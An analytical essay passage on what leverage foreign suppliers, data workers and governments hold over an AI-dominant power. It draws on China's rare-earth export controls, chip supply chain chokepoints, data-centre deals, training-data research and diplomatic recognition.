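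Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies this idea to the supply chain behind AI and shows why such a hold rarely works through prices. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by only θ%. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, tripling rare-earth prices would add just 0.1% to the cost of a car, which implies a cost share of about 0.05%. A carmaker could pay ten times the normal price with little effect on its costs, but it can't sell a car whose motors lack their rare-earth magnets. The supplier can therefore do far more damage by refusing to sell than by charging more.

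### China's share of the magnet chain

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Four of them go into the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and robots. The table gives figures for those four metals from the IEA's *Rare earth elements*. The last two columns exclude both China and Myanmar.

| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Outside demand that outside producers could meet now | The same in 2035, with planned expansions of existing sites |
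|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 45% | about 50% |
| Refining | 91% | 20% | 25% |
| Magnet-making | 94% | 14% | well below 20% |

Geology explains only a little of this. China has about half of the world's known reserves, but Brazil has nearly a quarter, and India and Australia have 7 or 8% each. China made only about 50% of the main type of magnet in 2005. Akimitsu finds that refining is also more concentrated than mining for other minerals, and concludes that governments and companies created this concentration. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* cites an estimate that China invested about $57 billion in critical minerals between 2000 and 2021, compared with roughly $2 billion committed by the United States and Europe together.

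Annual sales of rare earths are worth about $6.4 billion. The IEA estimates that full export controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, about a thousand times as much. More than $1.5 trillion of that is in the United States.

### From export licences to a truce

China had used its position before. After Japan's coast guard detained a Chinese trawler captain near disputed islands in September 2010, Chinese customs stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan. Rare-earth prices rose about tenfold over the following year. Japan's government and companies then redesigned products to use less of these metals, and eventually cut the country's demand to 30% below its 2010 level.

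China's recent mineral controls began in 2023, when it required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) found that exports of every mineral it investigated fell sharply at first, and that the United States and the Netherlands were in practice cut off completely before any official ban.

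On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, mostly heavy ones, and for magnets containing them. Exports to almost every country dropped. *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer 2026) suggests that Chinese leaders may have seen no other way to cut off supplies to American arms makers, since other countries could have resold magnets to them. Some manufacturers held only about a week's stock. Suzuki suspended production of one model, and other carmakers cut output or briefly closed plants.

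In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. In the clearest exchange of concessions, it lifted the restriction in early July after China agreed to speed up approvals of rare-earth exports.

On 9 October China announced much wider rules. They restricted five more rare earths and the technology for refining rare earths and making magnets. They also required a Chinese licence for magnets made in other countries if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials were to refuse most applications for military use. The United States had long applied similar rules to foreign products made with American technology. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff.

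Trump and President Xi Jinping met near Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. For that period, China suspended the October rules and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also promised longer-lasting "general" licences, but kept the April licensing requirements. The United States delayed for a year a rule extending its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to Teer, it also lowered tariffs, stopped introducing new technology restrictions and withdrew some existing ones.

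It is hard to say how much of this was due to the minerals. The same talks covered port fees, farm purchases and the ownership of TikTok, and China also wanted to avoid the American tariffs above 100% that would have returned without a deal. But rare earths were clearly one of the main things Washington wanted. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the results listed by the White House included a Chinese promise to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

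China is now extending the truce for short periods at a time. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October rules for only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in mid-November. On 24 November China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). The two presidents plan to meet again at a G20 summit (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026)).

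Licensing also gave China information, much as the theory of hubs would predict. Teer writes that applicants had to describe their production sites, products and customers, which let Chinese officials map other countries' defence industries. China could use this information to choose more precisely which applications to refuse later.

### How far exports recovered

Evenett (2026), in *Divide and Rule?*, compares Chinese customs data for the six months after Busan with the same months in the previous four years. China exported 33.2 million kilograms of magnets, about a quarter more than the four-year average and well above the previous high of 28.3 million. The European Union received its largest shipments in four years, and Japan received 50% more than its average.

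The United States did worse than any other major buyer. It received 9% fewer magnets than usual, 60% less mixed and alloyed rare-earth metal, and no yttrium metal at all. Evenett suspects this was delayed punishment for the trade war, though he notes that shipments also depend on how much buyers order.

Teer (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, a September report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Teer says that exports of key materials have not returned to their original levels and that China has approved far fewer general licences than expected. Evenett and Teer disagree partly because they count different things. Evenett's data include ordinary magnets, which make up most of the trade, but leave out rare-earth oxides and compounds, as well as gallium and germanium. Teer considers all the controlled materials and focuses on arms makers, whose applications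 China has refused. A country could import record quantities of ordinary magnets while its missile factories ran short of heat-resistant ones.

Teer and Evenett disagree more directly about Japan. Teer says China stopped exporting certain materials to Japan in early 2026, after the prime minister suggested that Japanese forces might intervene in a war over Taiwan. Evenett finds no sign of a general cutoff in the trade data. Both could be right if China stopped sales of only a few products or to only a few buyers.

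The Council's report concludes that subsidising individual mines and factories will not be enough, because China controls many other inputs, including batteries, some chemicals and older types of chip. Teer wants the United States, Europe and other rich democracies to guarantee a market for non-Chinese producers by aligning their tariffs and government purchasing rules. He also wants them to threaten to restrict China's access to their markets and semiconductor technology. This plan suits a group of countries with large markets and some chokepoints of their own, and few outside populations would have these advantages.

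### How long replacement would take

New mines and factories would narrow the gap in the table but not close it. The IEA expects production outside China to fall short of non-Chinese demand in 2035, even if every project announced by early 2026 succeeds. Planned magnet production would use only about a third of the rare earths that planned mines could supply. Teer likewise thinks diversification is not on track to replace China's volume or range within a decade.

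These forecasts are based on the current plans of companies and governments, and a government that treated the shortage as an emergency could go faster. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, built a magnet factory in Estonia in a little over two years. The IEA puts the total investment needed over the next decade at $60 billion, a small sum for the countries involved.

Several things hold projects up:

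- **Price.** Refineries for critical minerals cost between 20% and more than 150% more to build outside the leading producing countries, and 50% more to run. Rare-earth prices have also been about three times as volatile as oil prices. Customers want proof that a plant works before they sign long contracts, while lenders want the contracts first.
- **Chemistry.** To separate rare earths, a refinery passes a solution through a long series of tanks, each of which slightly enriches one element. Separating heavy rare earths can take up to 40 times as many stages as separating light ones. Few companies outside China know how to turn the resulting oxides into metal.
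- **Skills and equipment.** Experienced staff are scarce, and China has restricted exports of the technology since December 2023. Only one supplier outside China makes the equipment for a key process that helps magnets withstand heat, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.
- **Permits and waste.** Rare-earth ores often contain thorium and uranium, so refineries leave radioactive waste. In Brazil, producers that generate such waste can currently dispose of it only by exporting it.

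The US government has mostly focused on price. It took a stake of about 15% in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals for ten years. From January 2027, US law will also bar the military from buying magnets containing Chinese material.

Suppose a complete cutoff cost the United States $1.5 trillion a year and lasted three years while new plants were built. By the same rough ceiling used for colonial labour, giving in would then be worth up to $4.5 trillion, plus the cost of the plants. A stockpile covering one year would reduce the losses to $3 trillion. The IEA estimates that such a stockpile, for all countries outside China, would have a net operating cost of about $200 million.

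Washington's concessions in 2025 were worth far less than $4.5 trillion. China never imposed a complete cutoff, and retaliation for one would have hurt it badly. Teer thinks China also avoided a cutoff because it would have set off an all-out effort to replace Chinese supply. By restoring partial supply, China kept customers dependent and made it harder for them to build up stocks. A supplier in this position gains the most by using its leverage sparingly. Two months before the April licences, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that using minerals as a weapon could gradually weaken China's leverage.

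### What AI and robots could speed up

The chemistry of separating rare earths looks the easiest part to speed up. The IEA lists data on how rare earths divide between liquids as missing, and automated laboratories could collect it day and night. AI could also adjust the separation tanks as the ore varied. The practical knowledge of Chinese magnet makers might take longer to learn. Much of it has never been written down, so an AI system would probably have to rediscover it by making magnets through trial and error.

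Robots could build plants faster and replace scarce technicians, but somebody has to make the robots and machine tools first. Some customers also need to test a magnet for months before using it in an aircraft. Better simulations may shorten those tests without eliminating them.

Permits and price depend more on politics. AI can write an environmental assessment in a day, but neighbours still need time to object, and courts need time to hear the objections. A government can shorten this process by changing the law, and it can solve the price problem by paying. An AI-dominant power would have plenty of money, so price would hardly restrain it.

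With determined government support and today's AI, three to five years seems plausible for the most important uses. Broad automation might cut that to a year or two. These are guesses based on how long it takes to build a single factory, and opening a new mine could easily take longer.

Automation would also increase the need for magnets before it helped replace China as the supplier. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2025 that China's controls were affecting production of its Optimus robot. Planned factories outside China would make about 57,000 tonnes of magnets a year by 2035. If each humanoid robot needed 3 kilograms of magnets, that output would supply 19 million robots a year, with nothing left for cars or wind turbines. China's leverage could therefore peak just as another country was trying to build its first large robot workforce. Designers might respond as Japan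 did after 2010, by developing motors that use less of the scarce metals.

### The chip supply chain

American AI companies also depend on several allies for their chips. The market shares below come from Akimitsu. The figure for Taiwan's share of leading-edge production comes from a 2021 source, and the share may have fallen since.

| Step | Main foreign holder | What gives it its hold | American production |
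|---|---|---|---|
| Printing the finest circuits | ASML, Netherlands: 100% of the machines | A machine and the know-how behind it | No complete machines; ASML makes light sources in California |
| Making leading-edge chips | Taiwan: 92% | Know-how in running the factories | TSMC and Intel make advanced chips in Arizona |
| Joining chips and memory in one package | TSMC, Taiwan: about 90% | Know-how and factory capacity | Large plants planned for about 2028 |
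| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea: about 57% | Know-how | Micron is American, but most of its advanced memory comes from Asia |
| Chemicals and silicon wafers | Several Japanese companies | Recipes and extreme purity | Partial |

These suppliers' advantage is mostly experience, which a rival can acquire with enough time. None of them depends on a rare natural resource. The minerals in a chip come from the refineries discussed above, and the Netherlands has no special deposit of anything ASML uses.

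**Lithography** would probably take the longest. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the company spent about two decades developing them with suppliers such as the German optics firm Zeiss. China has had a strong reason to copy them, because the Netherlands, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to sell them there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China's best AI models are still only some months behind the American ones, so the lack of these machines has slowed China but not stopped it.

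**Chip-making** is further along. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, after a delay that it blamed on a shortage of skilled workers. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer made there for its leading AI chips. Those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the factory had not ended US dependence on Taiwan. This problem is common with chokepoints, since a country that takes over one step of a supply chain may still depend on others for the next.

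Memory and materials look easier to replace. Micron, one of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, is American, although it couldn't quickly supply everyone if the other two, both South Korean, stopped. One of those two, SK Hynix, plans a packaging plant in Indiana. Japan has already restricted materials once, when it tightened exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019 during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean companies kept their factories running with stocks and other suppliers, while their government paid for domestic production. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

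These suppliers would also find it much harder than China did to refuse Washington. ASML needs American parts, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on American military support. The United States is already using its position to reduce its dependence. In January 2026 it agreed to lower tariffs on Taiwan, and Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip-making and other technology. Taiwan's position helped it win lower tariffs, but the investment would shorten the time the United States would need to replace Taiwanese chips.

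AI could shorten the time further. Much of a chip factory's know-how is in adjusting thousands of settings and tracing defects, which suits AI systems with access to the factory's data. But TSMC has no reason to share its data with a competitor. The machines are harder to replicate because each generation of parts takes time to make and test. Tom Davidson argues that a leader could rediscover ASML's expertise and become self-sufficient. This is plausible, but the Chinese effort suggests that it would take years even with great resources.

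### Sites and electricity in exchange for AI

A country without a chokepoint might still be able to offer land, power stations and quick approval for data centres. Leicht wants middle powers to trade these for guaranteed access to American models, and to use the models to defend any chokepoints they do have. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for.

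The attraction for the companies is real because a new American power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years. Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating power at the data centre, but turbines are also scarce.

The largest deal of this kind is with the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run the data centres. The Emirates also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to tighten its rules against passing American technology to others. In return it would get access to advanced American chips. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced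 the first gigawatt of the campus, starting with 200 megawatts in 2026, and OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available throughout the country.

Those terms give the Emirates less security than Leicht's proposal would. The 2025 announcements promised no permanent right to the newest models. Washington still had to license the chips, and G42 waited until November 2025 for permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading processors. The American limits on foreign access to models in 2026 showed that the government could also cut off the software without touching the data centers.

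The host would have leverage too, because it could cut the electricity. Losing 200 megawatts would be a nuisance to the American AI industry. Losing a 5-gigawatt campus would hurt it, since at full capacity the campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as all American data centres used in 2023. As with an oilfield, the host's leverage would grow once foreign companies had paid for the campus, but seizing it would achieve little if the owners disabled the chips. The Emirates would also be taking a large risk, because it buys American weapons and hosts American forces.

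The host country's bargaining position would last only as long as electricity remained scarce in the United States. That scarcity is partly a political choice, since Congress could make permits and grid connections much faster. An AI-dominant power with robots to build its power stations might not need foreign sites for long, unless it lacked enough land, sunlight or water.

Local people have sometimes had more influence over data centres than over mines or magnet factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a dispute over a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the centre's permit because the assessment had ignored the effect of climate change on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and promised an air-cooled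 one. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of electricity in 2024, the regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

Unlike the Chinese controls, the Chilean case gave residents themselves a better result, because a Chilean court could stop the project and Google was willing to obey it. Google also had other ways to cool its computers, so it gave up fairly little. An outside population would keep this kind of leverage only if its own government didn't give it up in an agreement.

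### Whether weaker suppliers could do the same

China is a bad model for most countries because it has nuclear weapons, the world's largest manufacturing industry and its own advanced AI developers. When it restricted magnets, the United States could respond with tariffs and export controls, but it could not realistically invade or organise a coup. China could also absorb a year of lost trade. An AI-dominant power would face no such opponent, so the 2025 truce is weak evidence about what that power would concede. The technical findings apply more widely, because a refinery takes the same time to replace whoever owns it, provided that the owner can keep the stronger side from seizing it.

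The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt, a metal used in some batteries, but has little other leverage. In February 2025, when prices were very low, it stopped all cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas that allowed 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it had produced in 2024. Cobalt prices more than doubled during 2025.

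Congo succeeded in raising the price of cobalt by withholding it, but the success was limited to price. Battery makers had stocks to draw on, and many were already switching to designs without cobalt. Congo also depends on China, which refines 79% of the world's cobalt and whose companies own several of the largest Congolese mines.

Congo's government needed protection more than a better cobalt price. In January 2025 the Rwandan-backed rebel group M23 captured Goma, the largest city in the east. Congo offered the United States preferential access to its minerals, hoping for help, and the two governments signed a partnership in Washington on 4 December 2025, alongside a peace agreement between Congo and Rwanda. Within a week M23 captured another city, Uvira. American pressure seems to have contributed to the group's later withdrawal from the city, so the offer of minerals may have brought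 Congo some diplomatic help, but it did not bring soldiers.

Indonesia did better with nickel by asking for something that foreign companies could profit from. It banned exports of raw ore in 2020 and told buyers to process it in Indonesia. Chinese companies built the smelters, and the country now produces more than half of the world's nickel. Its exports of nickel products rose from a few billion dollars a year to more than $30 billion. The European Union won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia kept the ban and appealed to the organization's appeals body, which no longer had any judges.

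Indonesia had advantages that a supplier to an AI-dominant power might lack. Chinese and Western companies were competing for its nickel, and nobody threatened to take the mines by force. The smelters also employed many Indonesians, which made the ban popular at home and spread some of the money beyond the government. Automated smelters would bring in tax revenue without the jobs.

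## Training data: what experiments show about the need for people abroad

A company that has copied a book can keep training AI on it, whereas a company that uses nickel has to buy more when it runs out. Owners of data therefore have less leverage than owners of a mine, unless the buyer keeps needing new data. AI developers use text that people abroad have published, and pay workers abroad to label examples and judge answers. They also collect records of what users type and what streets look like, and need knowledge of languages and places that the web barely covers.

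### Text that developers already have

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people have written. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. A newspaper in Nairobi can ask the archive's crawler to stop collecting its pages, but it can't take back copies already made. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that within a single year, site owners had asked crawlers not to collect about 5% of the text in one widely used dataset, and over a quarter of the text from its most important sources. A less scrupulous developer could ignore these requests.

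In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors who claimed it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office qualified, which excluded many foreign authors.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long the existing text will last. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, and at 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each number. Only 10 to 40% of web text is good enough for training, but developers can usefully repeat it a few times. Adjusting for both gives a stock of about 300 trillion tokens. In 2024 the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold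 a year, so they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The paper's median estimate for when training sets will reach the size of the stock is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

At that point a developer would be using all the suitable public text at once, but it could keep using that text. Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion new tokens in 2024, though crawlers can't reach much of this material. A shortage would give foreign writers leverage only if developers had no other way to improve their models.

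### Training on a model's own output

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* on what they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

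Developers have no reason to throw the originals away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the data in each round with adding to it. In the simplest case, linear regression, the error after n rounds is

replacing: e × n

adding: e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

where e is the error of the first model, which learned only from real data.

| Rounds | Error if each round replaces the data | Error if each round adds to it |
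|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00e | 1.00e |
| 5 | 5.00e | 1.46e |
| 10 | 10.00e | 1.55e |
| 100 | 100.00e | 1.63e |

The last column never exceeds 1.65e. Errors in small language models trained on children's stories also levelled off when the data accumulated. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that this happens even though the real data makes up a shrinking share of the total.

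*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, proving that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in bigger models. The results are compatible because an error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with the same amount of purely real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that collapse doesn't occur if newly collected real data gets enough weight in each round.

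This dispute matters more to developers than to people abroad. A developer that needs real text to limit the problems caused by synthetic text can mostly use what it has already collected. It needs new text to learn what has changed in the world, but a fairly small number of sources is enough for that.

### Learning from tasks a computer can check

Models can also improve through trial and error. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which had practised on maths and coding problems. The model made several attempts at each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody wrote or graded its reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

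People had still written R1-Zero's problems. In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed that step too, in a system called Absolute Zero. Their model generated its own coding tasks, ran the code to find the right answers and then practised solving the tasks. One fairly small model's average score on maths and coding tests rose by about 10 points.

METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete grew rapidly, mostly in software, where this kind of checking works well. But developers were also buying data from human experts, so we can't tell from METR's results how much of the progress came from trial and error.

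Both 2025 systems started from models that had already learned from a vast amount of human text. A program can check whether code runs but not easily whether medical advice would offend a patient in Mombasa, and developers still pay people for judgements like that.

### The people who label data

Data workers draw outlines around pedestrians in photographs, transcribe speech, and rate chatbots' answers. Nobody knows how many there are. The Star's *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026), an AFP report, gives an estimate of at least 200,000 in India's villages and small towns, supposedly about half the world total. But The Wire's *India's Data Workers* cites a 2024 estimate of only 70,000 for all of India, and Fairwork (2025) notes that one company, Appen, reports a workforce of over a million. Many people in such a workforce probably work only occasionally. The Philippines has tens of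 thousands of content moderators for Western platforms, according to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency.

The pay is usually low. GIZ reports rates of $1.50 to $2 an hour in some cases. Americans working on ChatGPT earned about $15 an hour, while Kenyans doing similar work earned under $2. The 57 Kenyan data workers surveyed for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), most of them graduates, had earned about $200 from their main employer in the previous month. One Indian company pays $275 to $550 a month. In the Philippines, 34 of 36 workers interviewed for The African's *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in digital sweatshops* (2023) said the platform Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay.

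Some workers are organising. Kenya's Data Labelers Association grew from 800 members in October 2025 to 1,100 by June 2026. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. In January 2026, workers in Dublin who train AI for Meta went on strike for union recognition and better pay. A global network, Data Workers United, held its first meeting in November with just over a hundred people online, according to Dachwitz (2026) in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*.

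### Why labellers have less leverage than colonial clerks

These workers are the closest present-day equivalent of the clerks and interpreters on whom colonial governments relied. Developers need their work, at least for now, and GIZ argues that even synthetic data needs people to check it. Like the interpreters, these workers control their own labor, so a government or mine owner can't sell it without their agreement.

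Data workers have great difficulty withholding their labor collectively, though. Many work alone at home, have signed agreements not to discuss their work, and don't know what the data is for. Silva found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediary companies in total. These intermediaries often depend on one or two clients, who can move the work elsewhere.

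A client doesn't need to use force, because so many people want the money. It can also check the work by giving the same picture to several strangers and comparing their answers, which is easier than it was for a French officer to check an interpreter. In how easily the work can be checked, simple labelling is closer to picking cotton than to interpreting.

Clients can also replace labellers quickly. Appen's American workers on a Google project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour in 2023. A year later Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, and moved the work to new suppliers. Google said it wanted greater efficiency, so the rise may not have been the reason. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) reports that in September 2025 GlobalLogic fired almost 250 people who were helping to train Google's Gemini, after several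 had complained about pay and conditions.

Kenya then lost one of its main employers in the industry, the outsourcing company Sama. Sama tried and failed to keep its contract with Meta in April, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was in liquidation, which it blamed on lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

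Suppose those 1,108 people each worked 2,000 hours a year, and Meta's only alternative was to hire Americans at $15 an hour instead of Kenyans at $2. If wages were the whole cost, replacing them would cost Meta an extra $29 million a year, so that is the most it could save by giving in to a strike. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, or $23 million an hour. In reality, Meta could also hire workers in India or the Philippines, which makes the maximum saving even smaller.

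Labelling a road sign usually requires no local knowledge. The founder of an Indian labelling company told AFP that "anybody can be anywhere and do the things." By contrast, a French governor couldn't replace an interpreter in Upper Guinea with one from Indochina, who would not have known the language or the chiefs.

AI can now do some of the grading that human labellers do. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one set of models on people's preferences between summaries and another on an AI's preferences. Human judges preferred the first set's summaries to a basic model's 73% of the time and the second set's 71% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. An AI grader might share the blind spots of the model it grades, so developers still need some human checks.

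Developers are also buying more expert work. Outlier, which belongs to the labelling company Scale AI, has offered $30 to $50 an hour for biologists, Malay speakers and people who can write code in Spanish. In India, part-time clinical annotators can get 900 to 1,500 rupees an hour, about $10 to $17, according to Mint's *Meet Indian experts training AI models* (2025). Experts are harder to replace, but developers can reuse their work. For a 2025 test called HealthBench, OpenAI had 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries write nearly 49,000 scoring criteria. An AI can apply those criteria to any number of new answers without more work from the doctors.

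### Records of users, streets and homes

Most consumer users of Claude live outside the United States, so foreigners provide a large share of the conversations from which developers learn what people want and where a model fails. A government can interrupt the supply of data from its people. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts because Ireland's data regulator asked it to. It went ahead in May 2025, after making it easier for users to object. The delay gave Europeans some privacy, but Meta trained and released new models without the posts in the meantime, and there is no sign that the delay slowed it down much.

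China went further with records from cars. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla export driving video from its cars there, and that the American government would not let it train AI in China. Tesla didn't need the Chinese video for its software for American roads. For Chinese roads, it used videos that anyone could find on the internet. After Tesla released new driving software in China in February, owners complained that the cars broke local traffic rules, for example by using bus lanes.

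Both cases suggest that local records are mainly useful for serving local people. A foreign company denied those records loses about as much as its local business is worth, which might be very little to an AI-dominant power. Policing a hostile population is different because it requires knowing who has joined the rebels.

Training robots may require people abroad for longer. Dachwitz mentions Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile who films her housework so that developers can train robots on it. Text can't replace this kind of footage, which is much scarcer than text. But a robot can learn to wash a mug in almost any country, and once enough robots are at work, they will record their own successes and failures.

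### Languages the web barely covers

Hindi has roughly 600 million speakers but makes up only about 0.2% of Common Crawl. Models do worse in such languages, though the gap is closing. OpenAI paid professional translators to put a broad exam, mostly on school and university subjects, into 14 languages. In 2024 its GPT-4o model scored about 84% in Spanish and 62% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in and around Nigeria. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored about 91% and 81%, narrowing the gap from 22 points to 10. New Yoruba text may have helped, but a model can also learn chemistry in English and answer questions about it in Yoruba. The questions were originally American, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either model can answer questions about Lagos.

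A model can learn a lot from a little good data. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. These materials required the speakers to cooperate with only one linguist, once. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such experiments comes from the translated sentences rather than the grammar.

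In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days for Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. Te Hiku refused to sell the recordings to a foreign company and used them to build its own speech recognition. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model whose training data included 1,381 hours of web audio classified as Māori. Te Hiku had kept its carefully labelled recordings but could not control the Māori audio already online.

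### Data laws and a data cartel

Data-localisation laws require companies to store certain data inside the country. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that opposes most such laws, counted 62 countries with them in 2021, up from 35 in 2017. Some require only a local copy, which helps the police and regulators but leaves a company free to train on another copy abroad. Even a ban on exporting the data may not prevent a company from training a model inside the country and exporting the model. A government that wants leverage has to control how companies use the data as well as where they store it.

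In Foreign Policy's *Who Will Win the Race for AI?* (2019), the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that countries bargain over data together. He feared a "data colonialism" in which companies would collect information everywhere, process it in the United States or China, and use it to control the rest of the world. He argued that technology companies should pay for data, just as mining companies pay for iron ore. In his view, an organisation of data-exporting countries could give its members much more leverage, and a share of the profits would help them when robots took their workers' jobs.

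Unlike OPEC, such an organisation would be selling something of which each extra unit adds very little. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that the part of a language model's error due to limited data is

B / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens and B is a constant. If countries that supply 10% of the tokens withdraw them, this part of the error rises by about 3%. For a very large model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that adds less than 0.2% to the total error. Somebody who has published a million words has supplied about one eight-millionth of such a dataset. The formula describes general text, so it understates the loss if the missing 10% includes nearly everything in Yoruba.

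A cartel would also have trouble keeping its members. Suppose ten countries hold similar hospital records, and a developer would pay up to $1 billion for one country's set but only $20 million for each further set. Together they could charge up to $1.18 billion, or $118 million each. A country that sold its set alone for $300 million would more than double its income and leave the other nine with records worth $20 million each. A defector does less harm in OPEC, because it can sell only the oil it pumps, so the other members' oil keeps most of its value. A single data defector, which might be a hospital clerk who copies the records, can supply every buyer.

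Indonesia once won a concession by withholding information that nobody else could provide. In 2007 it stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Old samples were a poor substitute because the virus kept changing, and rich countries feared that the next pandemic would begin with a strain they had never seen. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on new rules, under which vaccine makers that use the shared samples promise part of their production in a pandemic. This should give the WHO about 10% of the world's supply as it is made.

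## Legitimacy and recognition: the diplomatic record and opinion surveys

Indonesia could bargain with its virus samples because nobody else had them. Similarly, each government alone decides whether to accept what another state does. An AI-dominant power could occupy a port with robots, but it would still need other governments' agreement before their courts treated the port as its property. Acceptance may be formal recognition of a government, a border or a title to territory. It may also be legitimacy, the belief that a power has a right to rule or lead, which makes people comply without force.

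### What a strong state gains from acceptance

In 1991 the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait with the approval of the UN Security Council, and its allies paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without such approval and paid nearly all the cost. Approval explains only part of the difference, because Kuwait and Saudi Arabia paid much of the 1991 bill and had their own reasons to want Iraq beaten. Consent can also give a state bases that it would otherwise have to seize or do without, as the United States gained in Greenland through its 1951 agreement with Denmark.

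A recognised title makes an asset easier to sell. Morocco began taking over Western Sahara in 1975, and most states have not recognised the territory as Moroccan. In 2017 a South African court detained a ship carrying about 50,000 tonnes of phosphate from a mine in Western Sahara. The next year the court ruled that the Moroccan exporters had no right to sell the cargo. Some foreign companies have stopped buying the phosphate, though the mine still exports it.

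Approval abroad can also help a government at home. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) studied American military disputes since 1945 and found that the president's approval rating rose by up to 9 points more when the Security Council supported the action.

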